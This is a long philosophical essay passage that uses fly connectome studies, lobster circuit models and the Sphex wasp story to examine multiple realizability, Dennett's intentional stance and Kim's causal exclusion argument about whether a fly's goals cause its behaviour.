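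Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about whole sciences in 1974. People can pay for things with coins, cheques or strings of shells, and a law of economics may hold for all these payments. A physicist could describe each payment, but the physical descriptions would have nothing in common that explained why the law held. Fodor thought the same was true of the states psychologists study, so psychology wouldn't reduce to neuroscience even if every mental event were a physical event.

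Degeneracy is the production of the same function by structurally different circuits. It requires less than multiple realizability, because the function doesn't have to be psychological and the circuits may differ only in degree, for example in how strong their synapses are. To establish multiple realizability, someone also has to show that the shared function is a psychological state and that the circuits differ in kind.

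### How much do fly brains agree?

Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared three half-brains: the left and right halves of the FlyWire brain, and the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. They sorted the neurons into cell types and checked whether two types connected in one half-brain were also connected in the others.

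| Connection between two cell types | How often it recurs |
|---|---|
| Any connection in the hemibrain | 53% also appear in FlyWire |
| A single synapse in the hemibrain | 42% appear in a given half of FlyWire, 16% in both halves |
| More than ten synapses in any half-brain | Over 90% appear in the other two |

Strong connections make up 16% of all connections but contain about 79% of the synapses. So two flies differ in a large share of their connections, but mostly in weak ones. Winding and colleagues found the same pattern in the larva, where over 95% of connections with at least ten synapses appeared on both sides of the brain.

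Much of the variation in wiring between flies also occurs within a single brain. Only about 60% of the connections on one side of the FlyWire brain recur on the other, which is not much better than the match between two flies. *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* reports that neurons of the same type in the smell pathway vary about as much within one brain as across two.

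Connections vary more in strength than in whether they exist. A connection with 30 synapses in the hemibrain has 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of such connections have fewer than 13. Some of this variation comes from mistakes in the maps. In simulations by Schlegel and colleagues, missed and falsely detected synapses could account for about 65% of the variation in strength between the two halves of FlyWire. They advise against treating a difference of 30% or less as meaningful. Other differences are probably real. For example, a descending neuron called DNp42 receives 34 synapses from one cell type on the right side of the FlyWire brain, but none on the left or in the hemibrain.

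The claim that flies share their cell types is slightly circular. Schlegel and colleagues define a type as a group of neurons that are more similar to a group in another brain than to any other neurons in their own, so a group that didn't recur wouldn't count as a type. They adopted this definition after failing to find about a third of the hemibrain's proposed types in FlyWire. But the definition doesn't guarantee that most neurons will fit into such groups, and most do. When Berg and colleagues later matched the male connectome to FlyWire, they had to revise the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons.

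Males and females differ more, but still not much. Berg and colleagues found that 8,069 brain cell types, about 94% of the total, have the same form in both sexes. Another 138 have different forms, 289 are found only in males and 71 only in females. According to MRC LMB, 4% of neurons in the female brain and 12% in the male brain are wired differently between the sexes.

### When a difference in wiring matters

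Small differences in wiring between the sexes can have large effects. Neurons called vpoEN respond to the song a male makes with his wings. In females, they excite descending neurons that open the vaginal plate, which allows mating. Males have vpoEN neurons of the same shape but lack those descending neurons. Their vpoEN neurons connect instead to a type of P1 neuron, part of a group that promotes courtship and aggression. Berg and colleagues infer that the same song signal takes a different route in each sex.

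The same type of neuron seems to contribute to accepting a mate in one sex and competing for one in the other, because it connects to different neurons in each. This is almost the reverse of multiple realizability. Anyone who wanted to identify a desire with activity in a particular cell type would also have to say which other cells it acts on.

Wiring differences can also matter between flies of the same sex. In one experiment, flies walked back and forth between two black stripes on opposite sides of an arena, with a moat that kept them from reaching either stripe. Some kept to a narrow path and others wandered, and each fly walked in much the same way when biologists tested it again over several days. Breeding from the straightest walkers didn't produce offspring that walked straighter, and inbred flies varied as much as others, so genes don't seem to explain the difference.

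The team then looked at the dorsal cluster neurons, a group of visual cells whose number and wiring vary a lot, even between the two sides of one brain. In 103 flies, the more the wiring differed between left and right, the straighter the fly walked. The correlation between asymmetry and wandering was −0.67, so asymmetry accounted for about 45% of the variation in wandering. Silencing the neurons removed the correlation. Blocking the view from one eye also made flies walk straighter. The team first showed this in 20 flies chosen because they wandered, and those flies might have walked straighter on a second test anyway, but the effect also held for the flies as a group.

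A belief-desire explanation would not capture this difference. "It is heading for the stripe" fits both the flies that walk straight and the flies that wander. The two groups need not differ in how much they want the stripe, and the wiring explains how well each fly heads for it.

### When it doesn't

Some differences in wiring have little effect because others compensate for them. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in a model, with three neurons and seven synapses, of the circuit that produces the fast rhythm of a lobster's stomach. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

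About 20% of these circuits made the neurons fire in bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters to set an acceptable range for each of 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasts. 452,516 circuits still passed. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, including zero, and still belong to a working circuit. The seventh, between the two neurons that follow the pacemaker, had to be weak in nearly every case, as it is in real lobsters.

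The details still matter. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, so a strength that works in one circuit may be wrong in another. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* also points out that circuits may behave alike under normal conditions but respond differently to a disturbance. For example, an electrical pulse that shifts the timing of a rhythm can reveal how strongly particular neurons are connected. The same explanation could therefore work for two lobsters' ordinary rhythms but not for their circuits' responses to stress.

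Schlegel and colleagues found something similar in the fly's mushroom body. The FlyWire fly has about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side, while the hemibrain has 1,917. Most of the extra cells belong to one type, which is nearly twice as common in FlyWire. Each of these cells receives signals from about 5.8 kinds of odour neuron on average in FlyWire, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. As a group, they receive the same share of the incoming odour signals in both flies and supply a similar share of the input to the output neurons. The balance between excitation and inhibition is also about the same.

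Taking fewer inputs per cell makes sense when there are more cells. In Schlegel and colleagues' model, the larger population separated different odours best with fewer inputs per cell than the smaller one did. Both flies may therefore have been about equally good at telling odours apart, although we can't tell from anatomy how well either one did it.

### The same site, different directions

The fly's compass is a better example for questions about goals. Each fly learns its own alignment between the ring of EPG neurons and the outside world. When a bright bar is straight ahead, EPG activity might be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another.

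This difference also affects the goal signal. When Mussells Pires and colleagues used light to set the FC2 activity, each fly held a consistent course for each site they stimulated, but the course for a given site differed from fly to fly. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* attributes this to the fan-shaped body, where the FC2 neurons lie, taking its frame of reference from the EPG neurons.

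Suppose we measure positions in both structures as angles. Let $H$ be the fly's heading relative to the bar, and let $a$ be the position of the EPG activity when the fly faces the bar. The EPG activity is then at $H + a$. If a laser holds the FC2 activity at position $P$, the fly stops turning when the two match:

$$H + a = P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H = P - a$$

Here are the courses this predicts for two flies with different alignments:

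| FC2 site | Fly with $a$ = 0° | Fly with $a$ = 120° |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 90° to the right of the bar | 30° to the left of the bar |
| 270° | 90° to the left of the bar | 150° to the right of the bar |

Aiming the laser at the same site sends the two flies in different directions, but moving it halfway across the structure reverses the course of both. The alignment $a$ doesn't affect how well they steer, because the PFL3 neurons respond to the difference between the heading and the goal, and $a$ is part of both, so it cancels.

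A fly's FC2 activity is a goal of walking 30° to the left of the bar because of how it relates to the heading signal and how that signal lines up with the fly's surroundings. Nobody could therefore work out where a fly was trying to go from its FC2 activity alone, even with a perfect recording. If biologists copied the activity from one fly into another, the second fly would probably set off in a different direction.

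The variation between flies is only indirect evidence for this, but the compass slips that Dan and colleagues saw also support it. Those slips seem to have changed a fly's course without changing its goal signal. A stricter test would measure each fly's alignment first and use it to predict the course that each site produces.

### Is any of this multiple realization?

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think multiple realization is much rarer than Putnam and Fodor assumed. In *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), they point out that two watches don't count as different realizations of a watch just because one has a slightly longer minute hand, since the difference has to be relevant. They also think that anyone who uses multiple realization to reject the identity of mind and brain must explain which differences are relevant.

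They offer an account of their own, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Multiple Realization Book* sets out as a four-part recipe. Applied to a mental state in two flies, it requires that:

1. psychology puts the two states in the same kind;
2. neuroscience puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that make neuroscience separate them are among those that make psychology group them together;
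4. the neural difference isn't just the counterpart of a difference that psychology already recognises within the kind.

Several of the fly cases fail at least one of the conditions. In the left half of the FlyWire brain, a bundle of visual fibres takes an unusual route round the mushroom body but still reaches its normal targets. The route contributes nothing to what the neurons do, so this case fails the third condition. The case of the dorsal cluster neurons fails the fourth, because the flies with different wiring also walk differently.

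The mushroom body is harder to classify. The number of Kenyon cells and the number of inputs to each both help the fly tell odours apart, so the differences are relevant. Some philosophers count this kind of compensation as multiple realization, since changes in two physical properties offset each other and leave a third unchanged. Polger and Shapiro would probably call it "mere variation", their term in The Brains Blog's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* for individual differences. That description seems better here because both flies have the same cell types connected in the same general pattern.

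For the compass, the answer depends on how neuroscientists classify FC2 activity. If they classify it by location, two flies with the same goal can be in different neural states, so a goal can't be identical to activity at a particular site. But neuroscientists already describe this circuit by how FC2 activity relates to EPG activity. Described this way, two flies returning to the odour are in the same kind of neural state, so the second condition isn't met.

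Critics of Putnam's argument have long made this reply in a more general form, suggesting that states which look physically different may share a neural property, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* explains. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale have argued that brain mapping undermines claims of multiple realization, although *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes this.

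The reply is too easy if the neural description can be as coarse as we like. "Some activity that sets the animal's course" would fit almost any animal that moves, but it only describes a function and adds the word "activity". A fair neural description should identify its parts without first mentioning the goal. The description of the fly's circuit meets this requirement, since biologists can identify EPG, FC2 and PFL3 neurons by their shapes and connections. Schlegel and colleagues re-sorted the family of neurons that includes FC2 using connections alone. They found seven types that recurred in all three half-brains, five of which matched the hemibrain's types one to one.

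The fly data support degeneracy but give little support to multiple realizability. Differences between flies rule out an explanation that relies on exact synapse counts or on one site in the fan-shaped body, but an explanation in terms of cell types, their strong connections and the relation between two signals could still hold. Differently wired flies therefore share a description other than "heading for the remembered edge", and someone who thinks the mechanism makes desires redundant can accept all the variation found so far.

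Comparing flies with one another is not a very hard test, because they inherit nearly the same plan for building a brain. An octopus that turned back towards a lost scent would have no FC2 or EPG neurons, so no description in terms of the fly's cell types could cover both animals. "It compares a stored direction with its heading" might cover both, but that describes a procedure, at Marr's middle level, without referring to desire.

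## Is the intentional stance still useful once the physics is known?

The circuit that steers a fly compares a stored direction with the fly's heading, a description that doesn't include desire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that beliefs and desires can still be real, even for an observer who knows all the physics, because they describe a pattern in an animal's behaviour. His view doesn't require finding a desire in the brain, so a complete simulation of the fly wouldn't refute it just by leaving desires out.

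### Three ways to predict

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a rough version of this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.

Someone taking the design stance ignores what an object is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail if the clock breaks or somebody fills it with liquid helium, and then we have to use physics instead.

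We take the intentional stance toward something when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has experienced, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act in the way that would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. A hungry fly that has just lost the smell of vinegar on its left ought to want food and to believe that food is to the left, so we predict that it will go left. Dennett thinks this strategy works on people, most other mammals, insects and even clams.

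Dennett also makes the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have them. He excludes a lectern because we already know it will stay put. We could predict this by supposing that it wants to be where it is, but the supposition gives us no new predictions.

### What the Martians miss

The trouble with this reply is that the intentional stance may help us predict people only because we can't do the physics. Dennett discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a simple thermostat. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* says the worry is that whether we have beliefs would then depend on who is observing us.

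Dennett answers that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still miss something. He or another broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians didn't know this, they would have failed to see a real pattern.

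He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away, so the human's success would look like magic to it.

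This shows that there is a pattern to find, but not that physics hides it. The Martians could repeat their calculation from thousands of slightly different starting points and notice that the car nearly always arrives. Someone with a perfect simulation of a fly could likewise start it at many headings and notice that it always ends up facing the same way. They would then have discovered a pattern that we can find with little calculation by using the intentional stance. To describe it, they would need terms that aren't in the simulation's equations, such as "the same bearing", but this is a geometrical term that they could use without thinking that the fly wants anything.

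### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, to make the idea of a pattern more precise. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Random errors then change the colour of some dots. The least efficient way to send the picture is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions may take fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

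Suppose it takes 50 bits to state the rule. If nine dots are wrong, we can identify each with 10 bits, so the whole description takes 140 bits instead of 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing their positions individually would take more than 900 bits, but a more efficient code could reduce the total to about 780. If half are wrong, the picture looks like random dots and the rule saves no bits.

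We often don't need to predict the exceptions to a pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong and allows for the errors in his odds. Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong less often but takes much more work. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones replies, "look how rich I'm getting." Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that choosing between them depends on how much errors matter and how much effort we can spare.

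Dennett's best example for someone with a complete simulation is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off. That rule is all the physics there is, and nothing is hidden. In principle, patterns of cells could form a computer that plays chess, on a grid of around ten trillion cells. Someone who knew the rule could predict the computer's next move by calculating the state of every cell through many thousands of steps, or by working out what a good chess player would do. The second method is much faster, though it might fail if the program plays badly.

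### One angle or twelve million connections

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, flies walked at a chosen angle to a bright bar, and usually turned back to that angle after the scene jumped by 90°. We can predict where such a fly will end up from one stored number, its chosen angle, and nine bits are enough to give that angle to the nearest degree.

The network that Minnick and colleagues simulated has 172,433 neurons and 11,752,828 connections. Identifying one neuron takes 18 bits, so listing the receiving neuron for each connection takes about 210 million bits. Recording the number of synapses in each connection would take more. A modeller also needs a starting state, which in this model means at least two numbers per neuron, its voltage and its current input.

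This comparison is a bit unfair to the simulation, because the two descriptions cover different data. Suppose we make the scene jump 100 times and record which of six equal sectors the fly ends up facing. A plain list of the results takes about 258 bits, and the simulation is nearly a million times longer than that. If the fly returns to the sector containing its chosen bearing 80 times, an efficient code needs about 119 bits for the results, plus a few for the bearing and a fixed number to state the rule. The bearing is therefore a real pattern in these results by Dennett's test, at least once there are enough trials for the code to save more bits than it takes to state the rule.

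But suppose we want to know which neurons spiked in each millisecond. A plain list takes 172 million bits per second of activity, so an accurate simulation would become the shorter description within a few seconds. The simulation would also capture a real pattern in the spike data, about which we can infer almost nothing from the chosen bearing.

Between these two is the equation for the PFL3 steering neurons, which describes the fly from the design stance.

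| | Chosen bearing | Steering equation | Whole-network simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we have to supply | One angle | Heading, goal, a few fitted numbers and the preferred directions of 24 neurons | Nearly 12 million connections and a starting state |
| What we can predict | Where the fly ends up | Which way it turns and how strongly | Every spike and leg command, if the model is right |
| What we can't predict | The route, speed and timing of the turn | Which goal the fly will have | Very little in principle |
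| How it fails | The fly isn't holding a course, or its circuit is damaged | Another circuit takes over the steering | A missing or wrong part changes the result |

The flies had to be hungry and warm to hold a course well. An earlier study found that they typically did so after 8 to 16 hours without food and at 34°C. The stored angle doesn't show whether a fly is hungry or warm, so someone who relied on it to predict that a cool, well-fed fly would turn back might be wrong. The angle also doesn't help predict what happens when an experimenter silences ten PFL3 neurons, whereas the steering equation gives a fairly good estimate.

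The intentional stance does better than a fixed rule in at least one respect. The screen had a 90° gap behind the fly, where the bar disappeared. A rational agent that couldn't see its landmark should be less sure which way it was facing, so we would expect more mistakes. Mussells Pires and colleagues expected this too, and avoided wind directions that would put the bar in the gap.

In practice, the simulation would probably do worse than the single angle. Minnick and colleagues stimulated each region of the network in turn, although they didn't test a jump of the scene. Stimulating the protocerebral bridge, where PFL3 neurons receive the heading signal, had no effect on any other region. Most of the bridge's connections to other regions are inhibitory, so they do nothing in a network that starts out silent. The simulated PFL3 neurons would also steer the body the wrong way. An error like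 this can ruin every prediction about steering, although a modeller can trace it and try to fix it.

We don't know exactly how reliable the single angle is either, because the main analysis of the scene jumps left out trials in which the fly didn't return to its old course.

### The wasp and the cricket

Disturbing an animal is a good way to find out whether its behaviour only looks purposeful. Dennett's favourite example was the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, she did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in.

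Dennett referred to this story for 30 years. It seems to show that the intentional stance works on the wasp only until something unusual happens, when her apparent concern for the burrow turns out to be a fixed routine.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also found a colony of the same species whose wasps pulled the cricket in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test in America, and their wasp gave up the routine after four to seven moves. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although it was in the paragraph he seems to have relied on.

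In the most thorough test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps checked the burrow again every time, and ten broke out of the routine. Five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some wasps of another species turned round inside the burrow to get into position, so going in was not just an inspection.

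"The wasp always repeats the routine" and "the wasp learns to skip it" are therefore both poor predictions, which in Dennett's terms leave a lot of noise. Brockmann's results remove the main evidence that the wasp can't reason about her cricket, though they don't show that she does.

Keijzer suggests that people keep repeating the story partly because the experimenter has complete control over the wasp. In one study he cites, moving shapes that normally look alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. A similar reaction could mislead us about flies when experimenters use a laser to choose a fly's course. If FC2 activity sets a goal, the laser should change that goal, so this control wouldn't show that the fly is just a mechanism.

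### Looking for a goal in the brain

Biologists found the idea of a goal useful before they knew which neurons carried the goal. Flies corrected their course after a disturbance, so something had to store that course. Theorists had proposed models in which columnar cells in the fan-shaped body might do this. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore looked there for a signal that stayed fixed when the scene moved, and found one in FC2 neurons.

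This is some evidence for the pattern, since the search could have failed. If the FC2 signal had moved with the bar, as the heading signal did, FC2 would have been the wrong place to look. But that wouldn't have refuted the idea of a goal, because the team could have tried another cell type. We would know better how far to trust the intentional stance if we knew how often such searches fail.

In *True Believers*, Dennett separates the pattern in an animal's behaviour from any similar pattern in its brain. He thinks the first is well established for people and the second is a plausible guess. The order in behaviour might come from many small processes, none of which looks like a belief or a desire. On his view, even the digital sphinx, with its worm's wiring, could have a fly's goals if it behaved like a fly in enough situations. The FC2 signal is evidence that one part of the behavioural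 pattern, the chosen bearing, has a counterpart in the brain.

The word "goal" helped biologists find the neurons that keep a fly on course, but that is only weak evidence that flies want things. An engineer asking how a machine holds its course would also have looked for a stored angle and a comparison with the heading, so the term "set point" would probably have led biologists to the same neurons.

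### Useful but not true?

A description can be useful without being true. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most calculations, although Einstein's is more accurate, and "the fly wants food" may be a similarly convenient approximation.

Dennett replies that usefulness needs an explanation. A chart of the Maine coast helps sailors there more than a road map of Kansas does, because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrology also offers patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. If predictions based on beliefs and desires keep succeeding, they must capture some order in the behaviour. This seems right, but it only supports the part of the description that does the predicting, which is the angle in the case of a fly holding a course.

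Dennett also concedes that when predictions disagree, physical ones override design ones, which override intentional ones. But he thinks the better predictions usually require an unmanageable amount of computation, so Paul Churchland's expectation that neuroscience will replace beliefs and desires doesn't worry him much. A neural description that predicts a little more, but is nearly as long as a complete list of the facts, would be a poor replacement.

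The argument that predicting behaviour from physics takes too much computation is weaker for flies than for people, because researchers can now simulate a fly's whole nervous system. The bigger obstacle to such prediction is knowing the starting state. The bearing that a particular fly has chosen today isn't in the connectome, so researchers would have to get it from the fly's behaviour or from recordings of its neurons.

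Millhouse (2021) thinks Dennett's test leaves it unclear how real beliefs and desires are, and proposes a stricter one. If a physical system really has a pattern, a short computer program should be able to translate the system's states into that pattern. The fly's goal direction does well on this test. Mussells Pires and colleagues divided the fan-shaped body into 16 columns and calculated the position of FC2 activity from the brightness of each. The goal's bearing can then be found by correcting for how the individual fly's compass lines up with the bar. Nobody has a comparable program that reads a fly's desire for food.

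### Are patterns too easy to find?

Another worry is that patterns are too easy to find, since with enough ingenuity we could fit some scheme to any behaviour, as with the lectern. Dennett considers someone who gives each picture a name and sends the name "F" instead of 900 dots. The name is short, but a system that could name every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long. We have to count the whole scheme, including whatever the receiver must already know. Suñé and Martínez develop a more exact test from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another.

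We should also count the assumptions behind "it wants food". The phrase is short, but using it depends on much background knowledge about what hungry animals do. Relying on that knowledge is acceptable if it also helps us predict rats, bees and people, since we then use the same assumptions in many cases. Inventing a new desire each time the fly does something unexpected would be cheating.

Dennett accepts that two intentional interpretations of a person might predict equally well overall but disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. If a fly walks a long way on a straight course, "it wants to keep this bearing" and "it wants to get away from here" both fit its behaviour. After the scene jumps, a fly that only wanted to get away could carry on in the new direction. Flies usually turn back, which favours the first interpretation. But keeping a bearing might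 be the fly's means of getting away, so behaviour in this task may not settle what it ultimately wants.

### Would a steering controller do as well?

The most important objection to taking the intentional stance towards the fly is that we can predict its behaviour from the design stance without mentioning desires. When the scene jumps, the steering equation predicts everything that "it wants to keep its bearing" does, and also how strongly the fly will turn, so talk of wanting adds only convenience here.

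Dennett would probably accept this for a fly that did nothing else. He points out that the mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature. If we gave it several ways of sensing how cold a room is, and let it buy its own fuel and check for draughts, its states would fit fewer and fewer other jobs. He thinks there is no particular point in this process at which the machine acquires real beliefs. The fly's steering circuit on its own is close to the simple thermostat, since it will hold a course towards food, into a remembered wind or at an arbitrary angle to a bar. The whole fly is less like that thermostat, because smell, hunger and experience affect which course it takes.

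The intentional stance is therefore most likely to be useful for predicting which goal the fly will adopt, which the steering equation leaves open. If a fly learned in one place that an odour meant heat and then avoided the remembered odour in another, we could have predicted this from what the fly ought to want, but not from the steering equation alone. A larger design description might also predict it by adding a part that stores the value of each odour. That description would then include states that function much like beliefs and desires, so it would be hard to distinguish from the intentional one.

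So far, the evidence about how flies choose their goals doesn't favour the intentional stance. Flies that kept walking in a remembered direction long after an odour had gone behaved more like a controller with a fixed set point than like a rational agent.

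## If neurons cause the behaviour, what is left for a desire to cause?

Goals could help us predict what a fly will do without causing any of it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument seems to show that desires don't cause behaviour, because physical causes appear to exclude mental ones. An older problem was how an immaterial mind could move a body. Most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial minds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the problem has shifted to mental properties, and to how wanting something, as such, could make a difference to what a body does.

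### Kim's argument and a left turn

Suppose a fly has lost the smell of vinegar and turns left because, as we would put it, it wants to get back to the smell. A simplified version of Kim's argument has four premises:

1. Physical events have sufficient physical causes. The turn has one, which includes a pattern of activity in the fly's neurons.
2. Mental properties depend on physical ones. The fly couldn't have wanted something else without some physical difference. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience.
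3. Mental properties are nevertheless distinct from physical ones. Wanting to return isn't the same property as having that pattern of activity, perhaps because a different pattern could amount to the same want.
4. Effects don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes. Two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot, but it would be strange if everything an animal did were like that.

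It follows that the neurons caused the turn and the want did not.

According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim assumed that there are mental causes and concluded that mental properties can't be both dependent on physical ones and irreducible to them. He therefore rejected the third premise, and wasn't trying to show that desires do nothing. Anyone who uses his argument to show that neuroscience makes desires redundant has to defend that premise.

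Mapping the fly's brain doesn't make the argument any stronger. Philosophers have been debating it since at least 1989, when the only animal with a complete wiring diagram was a roundworm. The first premise is only that some sufficient physical cause exists, which people can accept without knowing anything about neurons. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes Kim's remark that the problem arises from "the very notion of causal explanation". Mapping the brain does, however, help biologists identify the physical cause of a turn, change parts of it and find out which details matter, and several replies to Kim depend on what they find.

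The argument may also prove too much by ruling out neurons as causes. FC2 activity depends on ions crossing cell membranes, much as the fly's goal depends on FC2 activity. If a lower-level cause always excludes a higher-level one, the ions exclude the neurons, and the neurons did not cause the turn any more than a desire did. Kim denied that his argument had this result, because a whole neuron can do things that none of its molecules can do alone. But all the molecules together, arranged as they are, can presumably do whatever the neuron does, so the objection is hard to dismiss.

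### Is the goal simply a neural state?

The simplest reply is that the fly's goal is a neural state. If so, "it turned because of its goal" and "it turned because of its neurons" describe the same cause, so the second explanation does not rule out the first.

Someone who gives this reply has to say which neural state the goal is. The best candidate is the relation between FC2 activity and the heading signal, but the goal could be identical to that relation only in flies and perhaps their relatives.

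Kim's own solution, functional reduction, allows for differences between species. It first defines a mental state by what it does. A goal direction, for example, might be whatever state sets the course that an animal turns to hold. Biologists then look for the state that does this, which in a fly may be FC2 activity in relation to the heading signal. In an octopus, it could be a different neural state. Each instance of having the goal is an instance of having the neural state, so it has the same effects. On this view, the goal is a cause, but it has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons.

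### How much detail should a cause include?

Other philosophers accept that mental states are distinct from neural ones and question what Kim counts as a cause. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021), a blog post, explains why Yablo thinks the red colour caused the peck and the scarlet colour did not. Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red, so "scarlet" is too specific. Yablo calls a cause proportional if it includes as much detail as the effect requires and no more.

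A cause can also be too vague. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, imagine a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. The cause of his recovery is that he took at least 150. "He took exactly 150" is too specific, because 200 would also have worked, and "he took more than 50" is too vague, because 100 would have failed.

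The valence in Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly works similarly. Fixing it close to its normal value of 1.41 rescued flies with a disconnected mushroom body, but fixing it at 0.7 worked equally well. All 20 flies still reached the odour after training lowered the valence to 0.44, and none did after it fell to −0.21. The proportional cause of the approach therefore seems to be that the valence was clearly positive, rather than that it was 1.41.

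The exact firing of a real fly's neurons is probably too specific in the same way. If one FC2 neuron had fired one spike fewer, the fly would presumably still have turned left. But how much detail is right depends on what we want to explain:

| Effect | Cause with about the right amount of detail |
|---|---|
| The fly turns left rather than right | Its goal is somewhere to the left of its heading |
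| It stops turning when it faces 30° left of the bar | Its goal is 30° left of the bar |
| One PFL3 neuron fires five spikes in a particular tenth of a second | The detailed pattern of input to that neuron |

Proportionality therefore doesn't favour the goal in every case. A biologist who wants to explain individual spikes needs the neural detail.

Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, considers a possible problem for his proportionality principle. If unnecessary detail about neurons disqualifies a cause, unnecessary detail about the outside world might too. The fly's FC2 activity relates to vinegar only because of where the fly has been. A fly with the same signals but no experience of vinegar would make the same turn, so "it wants to get back to the vinegar" seems to include too much. Yablo answers that this reasoning perverts proportionality and would destroy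 all causal relations. He may be right in general, but the worry is fairly serious in the fly's case, because flies also use this circuit to hold courses that have nothing to do with food.

McDonnell (2016) goes further and argues that proportionality does not help save mental causes from exclusion. The table suggests one reason to doubt that it helps. It shows why a less detailed cause can be better, but we could describe every cause in it as a state of the steering circuit, without mentioning desire.

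### Moving the FC2 activity

James Woodward's interventionism offers a more practical test, which is to change one thing and see whether another changes. According to the definitions in Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y under suitable conditions. The intervention must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with anything that affects Y by another route.

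The experiment in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* that used a laser to move the FC2 activity comes close to meeting these conditions. Flies might have reacted to the light itself, so the team kept the average laser power constant and, between trials, aimed the beam at a part of the brain without the light-sensitive protein. The weaker imaging laser may have activated some FC2 neurons between trials, so the team didn't analyse the flies' behaviour during those periods.

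By Woodward's test, then, FC2 activity helps to cause the fly's heading. But the laser changed both which neurons were active and which direction they signalled, so we can't tell from this result alone which change made the difference.

### When a goal excludes the neurons

List and Menzies offer a way to decide. On their account, one thing causes another if it makes a difference to it. The effect has to occur in all relevantly similar situations where the cause is present, and in none where the cause is absent. Here is how two candidate causes of a left turn would probably do, if we ignore the trials in which a fly doesn't respond at all:

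| Candidate cause | Does the fly turn left whenever it is present? | Does the fly not turn left whenever it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is to the left of the heading | Yes | Yes |
| The neurons fire in exactly this pattern | Yes | No, because a slightly different pattern with the same goal would still make it turn left |

If these answers are right, Kim's principle works in reverse. The goal causes the turn and excludes the exact firing pattern as a cause, even though the pattern was sufficient for the turn. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. It happens when a higher-level cause makes a difference to the effect, and the effect would still occur despite small changes in the neurons that produce that cause.

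If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson targets, the result would be reversed, and crimson would be the cause instead of red. List and Menzies also prove that both levels can count as causes in some systems. This happens when the higher-level cause makes a difference but even a small change in the underlying pattern would stop the effect. So whether exclusion holds, and in which direction, depends on the system and can't be settled by thinking about the word "cause".

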